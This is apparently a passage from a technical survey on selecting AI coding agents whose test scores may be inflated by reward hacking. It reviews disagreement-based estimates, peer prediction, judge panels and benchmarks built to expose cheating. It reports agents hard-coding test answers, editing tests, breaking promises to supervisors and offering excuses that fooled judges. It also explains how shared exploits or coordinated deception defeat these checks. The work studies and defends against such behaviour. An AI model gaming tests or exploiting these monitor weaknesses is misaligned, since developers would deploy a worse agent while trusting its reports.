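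The remedy is to compare occupancy measures, which record how often an agent reaches each situation and what it does there. Researchers can estimate the difference by training a network to distinguish between records of the two agents' behavior. *Correlated Proxies* uses this difference as a penalty during training. In its insulin task, the base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands, higher is better), and training on the proxy alone lowered it to −599.0. Adding a penalty on differences in actions gave −74.8, while a penalty on differences in occupancy gave −47.6, close to the −43.4 from training on the true reward.

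The paper also proves a guarantee that a developer could use for selection. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the trusted agent's own work, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be their standard deviations there. Then a candidate's gains over the trusted agent satisfy

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. When each task involves a single decision and the agents' choices don't depend on the task, it equals Σ p(a)²/q(a) − 1. It grows much faster than the Hellinger distance when a candidate often takes actions that the trusted agent rarely takes.

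On the older agent's tasks, passing the tests and repairing the fault have a correlation of 0.978. The bound then gives the following minimum true values.

| Agent | χ² | Guaranteed true value | Actual true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.80 |
| D | 1.62 | 0.686 | 0.72 |
| B | 8.98 | 0.552 | 0.56 |
| C | 1.04 | 0.382 | 0.50 |

Choosing the candidate with the highest guarantee selects A. This rule is also fair to the honest agent with the new technique. If the trusted agent's rare action had been sound, r would be 1, so there would be no penalty and the honest agent would keep its full score.

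The guarantee depends on r and σ_true, which come from true outcomes for the trusted agent's work and are not in the training record. The developer must also know r precisely. With an estimate of 0.99 instead of 0.978, D would rank above A, although B would stay below A at any value under about 0.998. The bound also applies only to candidates whose behaviors all occur at least sometimes in the trusted agent's work. If the trusted agent had never used an exploit, χ² would be infinite for B and D, and the bound would guarantee nothing about either. The same would be true for an agent with one sound technique that the trusted agent had never tried.

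## Agreement between models as a substitute for correct answers

A developer without a trusted agent can compare the candidates with one another, which requires tasks but no correct answers. A question often has one right answer and many wrong ones, so candidates that give the same answer are more likely to be right than candidates that differ. The candidate that agrees most often with the others is therefore probably the best. This method goes wrong when candidates make the same mistakes, and agents trained against the same tests may all learn the same exploit.

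### Estimating error from disagreement

*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) studied classifiers, which assign each input to one of several classes. It found that when a developer trains the same network twice with different random seeds, the rate at which the two copies disagree on new inputs is close to their error rate. The paper proves that the two rates are equal, averaged over training runs, if the runs are jointly *calibrated*. This means that whenever a share q of the runs picks a class, that class is correct a share q of the time.

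With two classes and calibrated runs, two random runs disagree as often as one random run is wrong. Suppose a share q of the runs picks class 1 on a group of inputs. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). If the runs are calibrated, class 1 is correct for a share q of these inputs. A random run then wrongly picks class 1 with probability q(1 − q) and wrongly picks class 2 with the same probability, so its error rate is also 2q(1 − q). At q = 0.8, both rates are 32%. But if the runs are miscalibrated and class 1 is correct for only 60% of these inputs, the error rate is 44% and the disagreement rate is still 32%.

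*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), which presents the same theorem, notes that networks trained with different seeds are usually well calibrated as a group. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when a developer most needs the estimate. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels, which the method was supposed to avoid.

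The theorem gives the average error of a training recipe, so it cannot separate two candidates from the same recipe. With at least three candidates and a stronger assumption, a developer can estimate each one's accuracy. If two classifiers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ choose between two classes and make independent errors, then

2 × agreement − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three candidates give three such equations, which determine the three accuracies if all the candidates do better than chance. For example, accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% produce agreement rates of 74%, 66% and 62%. If the two weaker candidates share some errors and so agree on 80% of inputs instead of 62%, the same equations give accuracies of 75%, 97% and 82%, so they rank the best candidate last.

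### Agreement-on-the-line

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, use agreement to predict how accuracy changes when the data change, for example when a classifier trained on clear photographs has to work in fog. For many such changes, a model's accuracy on the new data is close to a straight-line function of its accuracy on familiar data. Both accuracies must first go through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches differences near 0 and 1. Fitting this line directly requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks follows almost the same line:

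Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on new data) = a × Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

The simplest version of the method has three steps:

1. For every pair of models, measure how often their predictions match on familiar data and on new data.
2. Fit a line to these agreements to find a and b.
3. Put each model's accuracy on familiar data into the first equation to predict its accuracy on new data.

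For images with artificial fog, the agreements gave a = 0.870 and b = −0.239. A model with 90% accuracy on clear images should therefore reach about 81% in fog. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 80%.

A refined version also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the new data. On the eight datasets where the linear relationship held, its average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. It also worked on checkpoints from a single training run, with average errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two datasets, so a developer does not need many separately trained models.

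The line does not always fit well. On images of cancer tissue, it explained only 26% of the variation in the models' transformed accuracies on new data. The figure for agreement was similarly low, at 23%, and the developer can calculate it without labels and treat a low value as a warning. The refined version's average error on these images was 5.5 points, still smaller than that of the other methods tested.

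This method is less useful for choosing a model than for predicting its accuracy. When the slope is positive, the simple version ranks models in the same order on new data as on familiar data. A developer can use it to check whether an existing ranking should carry over, but not to correct that ranking. If the familiar score is the share of visible tests passed, coding agent B ranks first and stays first. The classifiers in these experiments had no exploits to learn, and their accuracy on familiar data was measured against correct labels.

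*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pretrained models adapted with a little further training. Copies adapted from one pretrained model can be too similar for the method to work well. The paper tested three ways to make them differ, which were varying the random starting weights of the final layer, the order of the training data, or the choice of training examples. Only different starting weights reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, copies agreed on new data almost as often as on familiar data even though their accuracy had fallen, so the method overestimated their accuracy. On corrupted images, the average relative error was 15% with different starting weights and 37% with reordered data.

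Models adapted from different pretrained language models, including Llama, GPT-2 and OPT, also followed the linear trend on question answering and text classification. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without further training, and the paper's main experiments did not include long written answers. A developer's candidates often come from one pretrained model, so their agreement could easily result from that common origin.

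### Language models share many of their errors

All these methods work only if the models' errors are not strongly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, they gave the same answer an average of 42% of the time on the larger leaderboard and 60% on the smaller one. Random choices among the wrong options would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

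Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using one model's answers as the answer key for the others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes were marked as correct, and understated the accuracy of models better than the one that supplied the key.

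More recent measurements show the same problem:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The average errors of two models on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 after limiting the influence of extreme questions. Mistakes in the answer key could account for part of this.
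- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, had an average correlation of 0.56. The three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

A simple formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent models. For n models whose errors have an average correlation ρ,

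effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Hossain and colleagues' main panel had ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21, which made it equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges were equivalent to 1.4. In the study of numerical estimates, 30 answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Adding models helps very little at such correlations, because the effective number of independent judges or answers cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation.

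### Agreement among the coding agents

For coding agents, agreement cannot mean identical text, because there are many ways to write a correct repair. The developer can instead run the repaired programs on new inputs and compare their outputs. The visible tests are unsuitable, because exploits return the expected outputs there and would agree with every correct repair. (Hidden tests, covered in the next section, also use new inputs but come with the correct outputs.)

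Suppose the pool contains only copies of A and B, trained with different seeds. An honest repair is right 80% of the time. Errors in honest repairs are independent, and no two of them produce the same wrong output. All the copies of B use the same exploit on the same 30% of tasks, and it always produces the same wrong output. The agreement between two agents is then:

- two honest agents: 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64
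- an honest agent and a hacker: 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.448
- two hackers: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.748

An agent's score is its average agreement with the other three.

| Pool | Score of an honest agent | Score of a hacker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 honest agents, 1 hacker | 0.576 | 0.448 |
| 2 honest agents, 2 hackers | 0.512 | 0.548 |
| 1 honest agent, 3 hackers | 0.448 | 0.648 |

With one hacker in the pool, selecting by agreement yields an honest agent, which the visible tests failed to do. With two, it yields a hacker, and the regret is 0.24. In larger pools, hackers can win even when they make up less than half. In a pool of 100 agents, 40 hackers are enough, because hackers always match each other on the exploited tasks, while honest agents match each other on only 64% of tasks.

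Comparing training recipes by disagreement fails in the same way. Two copies of A disagree on 36% of tasks and two copies of B on 25%, but A's true error rate is 20% and B's is 44%. A developer who trained each recipe twice and kept the one with less disagreement would keep B, the recipe that hacks.

The result for the original pool of A, B, C and D depends on whether B and D exploit the same tasks. The table assumes that they use the same exploit and that C's errors are also independent.

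| Agent | Score if B exploits every task that D does | Score if they exploit unrelated tasks | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.495 | 0.456 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.425 | 0.387 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.50 |

Ranking by agreement puts all four agents in the right order unless the exploits overlap, in which case D ranks first because it agrees with A on most honest work and with B on the exploits. Overlap seems likely in practice, since agents trained against the same tests would find the same weaknesses, and exploits gain most on hard tasks. A pool is probably safer if its agents were trained against different tests.

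### Peer prediction

Checking whether two models give identical answers works for multiple-choice questions but poorly for long explanations. Peer prediction instead measures how much one answer helps predict another. Researchers in mechanism design, the study of rules that give people good incentives, developed peer prediction to reward honest reports that nobody can check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models.

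Each comparison involves a source, a target and an expert. The source is the candidate being scored, and the target is another candidate that answered the same question. The expert is a separate model, which can be much weaker than either. It estimates how probable the target's answer is, with and without seeing the source's answer:

score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

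Suppose the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2 from the question alone and 0.5 after reading the source's answer. The source scores log(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. A misleading answer that lowers the probability to 0.1 would score −0.69. The source's final score combines its scores across all targets and experts. The expert also receives three earlier questions with both candidates' answers, which helps it learn how their answers are related.

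Qiu and colleagues prove that if the score determines everyone's payoff, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for all candidates to answer honestly and all experts to report honest probabilities. No participant can expect to gain by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that all candidates and experts start with the same beliefs about how the answers are related. If the experts are honest and these beliefs are correct, a candidate's expected score is the information its answers carry about the others' answers. Distorting an answer cannot raise this expected score because it cannot add information.

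However, another equilibrium can score equally well. If every candidate swapped "yes" and "no" throughout, their answers would still predict each other just as well, and experts who knew about the swap would give the same scores. The theorem covers a candidate that lies alone, but Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover candidates that coordinate their lies.

A second theorem allows different beliefs if the pools of candidates and experts are large and all beliefs come from the same distribution. Both pools should have at least this many members:

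(16c/ε) × log(c/ε + k/δ)

Here c measures how much the probabilities can vary, ε is the largest gain from lying that the theorem allows, k is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With c = 2, ε = 0.1, k = 4 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 1,500 candidates and 1,500 experts. The method may work with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

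Both theorems describe what happens when agents adapt to the score. But a developer choosing between finished agents applies the score to agents trained on something else, such as passing tests. Agent B has already learned its exploit and will not abandon it just because the developer starts measuring something new. Qiu and colleagues recognise that their theory alone would support the score only for models trained on it, so the case for using it in selection depends on their experiments.

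One experiment used Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters as candidates and a 7-billion-parameter model as the expert. The larger candidates generally scored higher on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects. The tests of deception used copies of a single model, some of which were told to give false but convincing answers. The researchers measured how well the scores distinguished honest copies from deceptive ones, and compared the method with asking the small model to grade each answer directly.

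Direct grading did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap grew, and still worked when the candidates were more than 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that this is because a weak expert can't work out the answer itself, so its prediction depends heavily on the source, improving a great deal with an honest one and suffering more from a deceptive one.

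The improvement was not uniform. In another test, the honest copy outscored the deceptive one on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which models served as expert and candidates. If questions are independent and the honest copy has a 70% chance of winning each one, it would win most of 25 questions about 98% of the time. With a 44% chance, asking more questions would make choosing the deceptive copy more likely. The 81% result used an expert larger than the candidates, so relative size does not fully explain the results.

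The choice of expert also matters for judging whether single answers are correct. The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and correctness.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion parameters | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. The negative values for larger experts are more worrying, because a developer who used an unsuitable expert would favour wrong answers. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a few tasks with known answers, so the method still needs some correct answers.

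The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The researchers suspect that models differ more in their starting beliefs outside the sciences. Many tasks that lack a measurable outcome, such as giving personal advice, may be more like the humanities than mathematics.

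**When several candidates are deceptive.** With four candidates and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive candidate scored below the honest ones. Two or three deceptive candidates scored above them, because related false answers help predict one another. The coding agents showed the same reversal when two of the four were hackers, for a similar reason.

In one counterexample, with an expert of only 0.36 billion parameters, honest candidates still scored higher when two of the four candidates were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. In a separate comparison, a given candidate would on average have scored higher by answering honestly while the others stayed the same, even with three deceivers. That result matters for training, but a developer choosing an agent compares the actual scores of different candidates.

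These experiments are closer to reward hacking than the classifier work is. Most of the deceptive models were following instructions to lie, but one test used a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback. In that test, peer prediction showed the same advantage with small experts. None of the tests used coding agents that share an exploit. Such agents might be harder to catch than models that each invent their own falsehoods.

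### Panels of judge models

Agreement can also be measured between the models that grade the candidates. An early example was the reward-model ensemble, a set of reward models trained on human preferences and often differing only in their random seeds. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree, guards against an answer that only one of them overrates. Researchers used these ensembles mainly to limit reward hacking during training. The ensembles offer little protection against errors that all the models learned from the same data, such as a preference for long answers.

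Judge panels use general language models in place of specially trained reward models. In Apartsin and Aperstein's *CoEval* (2026), models write the questions, answer them and grade each other. The developer supplies only a description of the task. The system gives more weight to judges that agree with the rest of the panel and to questions on which the candidates' scores differ:

candidate's score = Σ over questions [question weight × Σ over judges (judge weight × grade)]

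On science questions with known answers, the weighted score's ranking of 13 models had a rank correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for a plain average. Adding a judge that gave random grades lowered the plain average's correlation to 0.85 but left the weighted score's at 0.95.

The weighting fails when bad judges agree. In another test, Apartsin and Aperstein added six judges with independent random grades to a panel of four, and the six received essentially no weight. When they added five judges that shared a systematic error, those five received all the weight and the ranking reversed. Apartsin and Aperstein recommend using judges from different companies, but Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different companies shared about as many errors as judges from the same company.

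The 13 candidates were ordinary language models, so the result does not show how the panel would rank a model that games its evaluation. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained something closer to one, a model with 0.5 billion parameters that memorised 200 public test questions. It scored 100% on those questions, against 84.5% for GPT-4o-mini, but on new questions it scored 74%, against 81%. The new questions revealed the memorisation, but the researchers graded these answers against an answer key, so the experiment did not test the judges.

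Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, estimate the judges' reliability and the candidates' quality together. Their model is

P(judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ is the quality of candidate i and γₖ measures how sensitive judge k is to differences in quality. A judge that chooses at random has a γ near zero and hardly affects the ranking. With ten judges and 20 public chat models, the rank correlation with human preferences was 0.996, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally.

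Xu and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for quality and sensitivity. They also point out that γ measures a judge's sensitivity relative to the learned ranking, not its correctness. If most judges scored flattering answers higher, the method would learn to rank by flattery and treat the judges that didn't reward it as insensitive. Even perfect agreement with human preferences would not rule this out, as the GPT-4o update showed.

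In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models grade each other's answers and excluded each model's grades for its own work. The average grades had a rank correlation with accuracy of 0.88 on questions about common misconceptions and 0.76 on school mathematics problems. Self-assigned grades were less informative, with an ordinary correlation with accuracy of 0.54 on the misconception questions, compared with 0.90 for grades from other models. The paper treats agreement between judges as evidence of reliability rather than correctness, and it does not study models that misreport strategically.

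A more independent panel isn't always more accurate. Adding five smaller open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised Hossain and colleagues' effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, and the combined panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time. The three frontier judges from different companies were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges but were right 93.3% of the time. A panel with a low average correlation can also contain a group of judges with the same blind spot. Hossain and colleagues therefore recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure shared errors and choose a voting rule.

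Even weak judges could be enough for the coding agents. If the judges review every change that passes the tests and approve all genuine repairs, agent A ranks first once they catch more than 20% of exploits, about the same threshold as for the surrogate index.

The voting rule can change which agent the developer chooses. If each of five judges independently catches 25% of exploits, averaging their verdicts gives B a score of 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785, and the developer chooses A. A majority vote requires at least three judges to catch the same exploit, which happens only 10% of the time, so B's score rises to 0.83 and the developer chooses B. If all five judges miss the exploit, B scores 0.86 under either rule, the same as on the visible tests.

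## Tests designed to expose reward hacking

Comparing candidates fails when they share an exploit. A developer can instead build tasks on which cheating produces a recognisable result. Unlike the anomaly detectors of Pan and colleagues, these tasks require no trusted agent. The developer can hide some tests, set tasks that no honest agent can pass, or plant a shortcut in a task that an agent could also do honestly.

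### Hidden tests beside visible ones

The agent writes a program using one set of tests, and the developer then runs it on a second set that the agent has never seen. Code that detects the visible tests will usually fail the hidden ones.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems. Each agent could read and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten tests. They counted hard-coded answers and tampering with the tests as reward hacking. They also recorded "heuristic" solutions, which make some real attempt at the problem but work only for certain inputs. Nine problems had ambiguous tests, usually because the tests rejected some correct answers.

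| Behaviour | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Heuristic solution, 145 clear problems | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Reward hacking, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

Failing a hidden test doesn't prove that an agent cheated. Of the fourteen submissions that passed every visible test but failed a hidden one, seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Nine of the fourteen were on the clear problems, and only two of those were hacks. The hidden tests also failed to catch three heuristic solutions by Claude Code.

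*SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking as the gap between an agent's pass rates on visible and hidden tests. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the program. Smaller models had larger gaps. Both patterns could also come from honest agents that struggle to make many features work together, so the gap probably measures a mixture of cheating and ordinary failure.

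When choosing an agent, the developer often doesn't need to know why a repair failed a hidden test. If the test is sound, the repair is bad whether the agent cheated or made a mistake. The developer can therefore rank candidates by the share of tasks on which they pass both sets of tests. Ranking by the gap between the two pass rates would work poorly, because agents A and C in the running example would both have a gap of zero. Suppose the hidden tests accept every genuine repair and catch the same share of each agent's exploits.

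| Share of exploits caught | A | B | C | D | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.82 | B |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | A, B and D tie |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.77 | A |
| All | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 | A |

The threshold of one fifth is the same as for the judge models described earlier. If the hidden tests also wrongly reject a share f of genuine repairs, the threshold rises to 0.2 + 0.8f, or 24% when f is 5%. A partial detector can correct the ranking, but it has to catch the exploits that these candidates use. If the hidden tests catch all of B's exploits and none of D's, the developer deploys D.

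### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written specification. For example, if a function should return 4 under the specification, the altered test passes only if it returns 5. In another version, one test requires 4 and another requires 5. The agent's instructions are to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any flawed test. An agent that passes has therefore broken the specification or tampered with the tests.

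The researchers altered the tests for 349 real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. For the software bugs, they discarded any altered test that the known correct fix still passed. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) later used the contest problems to compare three Anthropic models from the same generation.

| Model | Software faults with contradictory tests | Contest problems with one altered test |
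|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | – |
| o3 | 49% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | – | 3.3% |

The last three figures come from Ghosh, who gave the models more tools than GPT-5 had in its contest-problem test, so they are not directly comparable with GPT-5's figure. He tested all three models under the same conditions. Sonnet 5.5 cheated about eight times as often as the larger Opus 5.5 and 13 times as often as the smaller Haiku 5.5, so a developer could not have guessed this order from the models' sizes.

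Small changes in the instructions also affect how often agents cheat. On contest problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one. On the software faults, letting the agent stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. The ranking of the candidates can therefore depend on the prompt, so the developer should test them with the instructions they will have in deployment.

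Detecting a tendency to cheat takes relatively few impossible tasks. If agents B and D used their exploits as often on these tasks as on ordinary ones, they would pass 30% and 10% of them, while A and C would pass none. Ten tasks would then have a 97% chance of exposing B, and 30 tasks would have a 96% chance of exposing D. Because exploits always pass in this example, the developer could also recover each agent's true value exactly by subtracting its cheating rate from its proxy score, which for B gives 0.86 − 0.30 = 0.56.

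That subtraction depends on agents cheating equally often on both kinds of task, which is doubtful. A fifth agent might always try a careful repair first and use an exploit only when the repair fails the tests. It would pass every ordinary task and, like A, genuinely repair 80% of them, but it would cheat on every impossible task, so the subtraction would give it a value of zero. It would still be worse than A in one respect, because its failures would look like successes. The contradiction may also prompt agents to cheat. In 16 of the 55 cases that Ghosh collected, the agent wrote special code for the altered test into its first attempt, before running any tests.

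Gabor and colleagues object that some passes in ImpossibleBench come from agents correcting a test that is wrong. They think this may be desirable, although it breaks the instruction not to touch the tests. An impossible task shows what an agent does when honest work cannot succeed, but the developer still has to estimate how often such tasks will arise in deployment.

### Planted shortcuts

In the third design the task has an honest solution and the shortcut is optional. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, asked seven agents to build models that predict a number or a label from a table of data. In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or one device, and the target for a row with features x from source e is

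y = β·x + bₑ + noise

A model can legitimately learn β, which is the same for every source. The offset bₑ differs by source and is unrelated to the features. Because the same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, an agent can predict a source's offset from its past results. This doesn't help on a held-out set with new sources. In another task, near-copies of the test rows are planted in the training data. In the third task, the labels are random with equal odds, so an honest agent has to report that it can't beat 50%.

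Each agent did 180 runs. In half of them the prompt warned against shortcuts of these kinds.

| Agent | Reward hacking without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

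The figures with the warning are more informative. Without it, the instructions forbade using the test labels but did not forbid looking up a repeated source, so an agent told only to get the best score could reasonably think this was allowed. The judges also defined reward hacking broadly, counting submissions with no deliberate exploit if they did much better on the public data than on the held-out data.

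Kimi K2.5's low rate is misleading because it logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%. An agent that does not take a shortcut may have rejected it, failed to notice it, or hardly tried the task.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants a different bait, a leaked solution or a set of leaked tests, in tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The benchmark flags a run only if the agent opened the planted material, so every flag is correct. The rates are lower bounds on cheating, because the agent may have cheated in some other way. A candidate that ignores one kind of bait may also take another. If agent B's only exploit is code that recognises tests, it could leave a leaked solution untouched and look as honest as A.

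*Countdown-Code* needs no judge on its main task because the researchers can calculate the true result. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also change the target or rewrite the program that checks the answer. A hack is an attempt that passes the check without solving the original problem. The researchers trained eight models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them only for passing the check, and only two learned to hack. They then trained the resistant models on about 15,600 example answers, roughly 1.2% of which cheated, before applying reinforcement learning. Despite this similar training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96% of problems, while Llama 3.1 8B hacked almost none.

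Current commercial models also differ widely in how often they hack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the safety company Gray Swan ran models through 25 scenarios five times each. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

### Judges and their errors

Impossible tasks don't require a judge, because any success is a hack. On ordinary tasks, suspicious successes have to be checked for hacking, and most of these studies used language models to do this.

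| Study | Judge | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, contest problems | Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Caught 86–89% of cheats |
| ImpossibleBench, software faults | Claude Sonnet 4 | Caught 42–50% |
| ImpossibleBench, software faults | Claude Opus 4 | Caught 57–65% |
| EvilGenie, clear problems | GPT-5 | Missed no known hack, with one false alarm |
| BaitBench | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | Agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs |
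| Countdown-Code's tests on other coding problems | GPT-5 nano | Moderate to substantial agreement with people (κ of 0.60 to 0.81) |
| Truthgate | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Caught 55 of 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest passes |

(κ, Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect.)

The good results come mostly from short contest programs, where a special case is easy to see. On larger programs, agents sometimes gave a plausible excuse. One agent was asked to stop using outdated settings but kept giving them priority because the altered test required it. The agent called this backward compatibility, and the judge accepted the explanation.

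Some of the figures are also weaker evidence than they seem. In EvilGenie, people reviewed only the submissions that at least one automatic check had flagged, so a hack that escaped every check would not count as a miss. In BaitBench, the judges saw the held-out scores, so the large drop in those scores for runs labelled as hacking does not independently confirm the labels. The two judges also disagreed on the coin-toss task, where one found hacking in 11.7% of runs and the other in 21.0%.

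Fixed rules did worse than a language model in Ghosh's study. They caught 27 of the 55 cheats, largely by looking for values copied from the tests, and missed special cases without such values. When asked for a final report, the agents admitted the special case in all 55 cheats, though Sonnet and Opus had never mentioned one unasked. This may not work for an agent that has learned to hide its exploits.

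If a judge catches the same share of every candidate's exploits, it needs to catch 20% of them to put A first, and even the weakest judge in the table catches more than that. But a judge that catches 42% of exploits across many models could catch nearly all of one agent's and almost none of another's.

A model's cheating rate on one test is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the software faults with one altered test, but on around 0% of the contest problems with a full set of tools, where Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on about 5%. The order was reversed on EvilGenie's nine ambiguous problems, where GPT-5 hacked four and Sonnet 4 hacked three. Nine problems are too few to establish a real reversal, but a developer would be unwise to rank candidates on a single benchmark of this kind.

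### Measuring what a model wants from its grader

These tests record whether an agent cheated. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, measures reward-seeking, a possible cause of cheating. Reward-seeking is the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's work.

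Their method, contrastive synthetic-document finetuning, gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs:

1. Choose a harmless coding habit f that has a clear opposite, such as writing text in single rather than double quotation marks.
2. Train one copy on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Half describe a grader that rewards f. The other half describe another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, that prefers the opposite.
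3. Train the other copy on similar documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and record how often each shows the habit.

The measure is then

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers the opposite) − R(grader prefers the opposite, other party prefers f)

where R is the share of answers that show f. A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of zero, and one that always sides with the grader has a gap of 100 points. When the researchers average over several habits, they replace each R with its log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), because a habit that is already very rare or very common cannot shift by many points.

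The researchers include the other party to rule out an innocent explanation. A model told only that graders like single quotation marks might conclude that users like them too, and use them to please users. The researchers instil the beliefs through training because a model may not believe such a claim in its prompt, or may suspect a test.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap favouring the grader over each other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks, but results were mixed on some others, including realistic multi-step programming.

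Another experiment put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its work only by using it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke it, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
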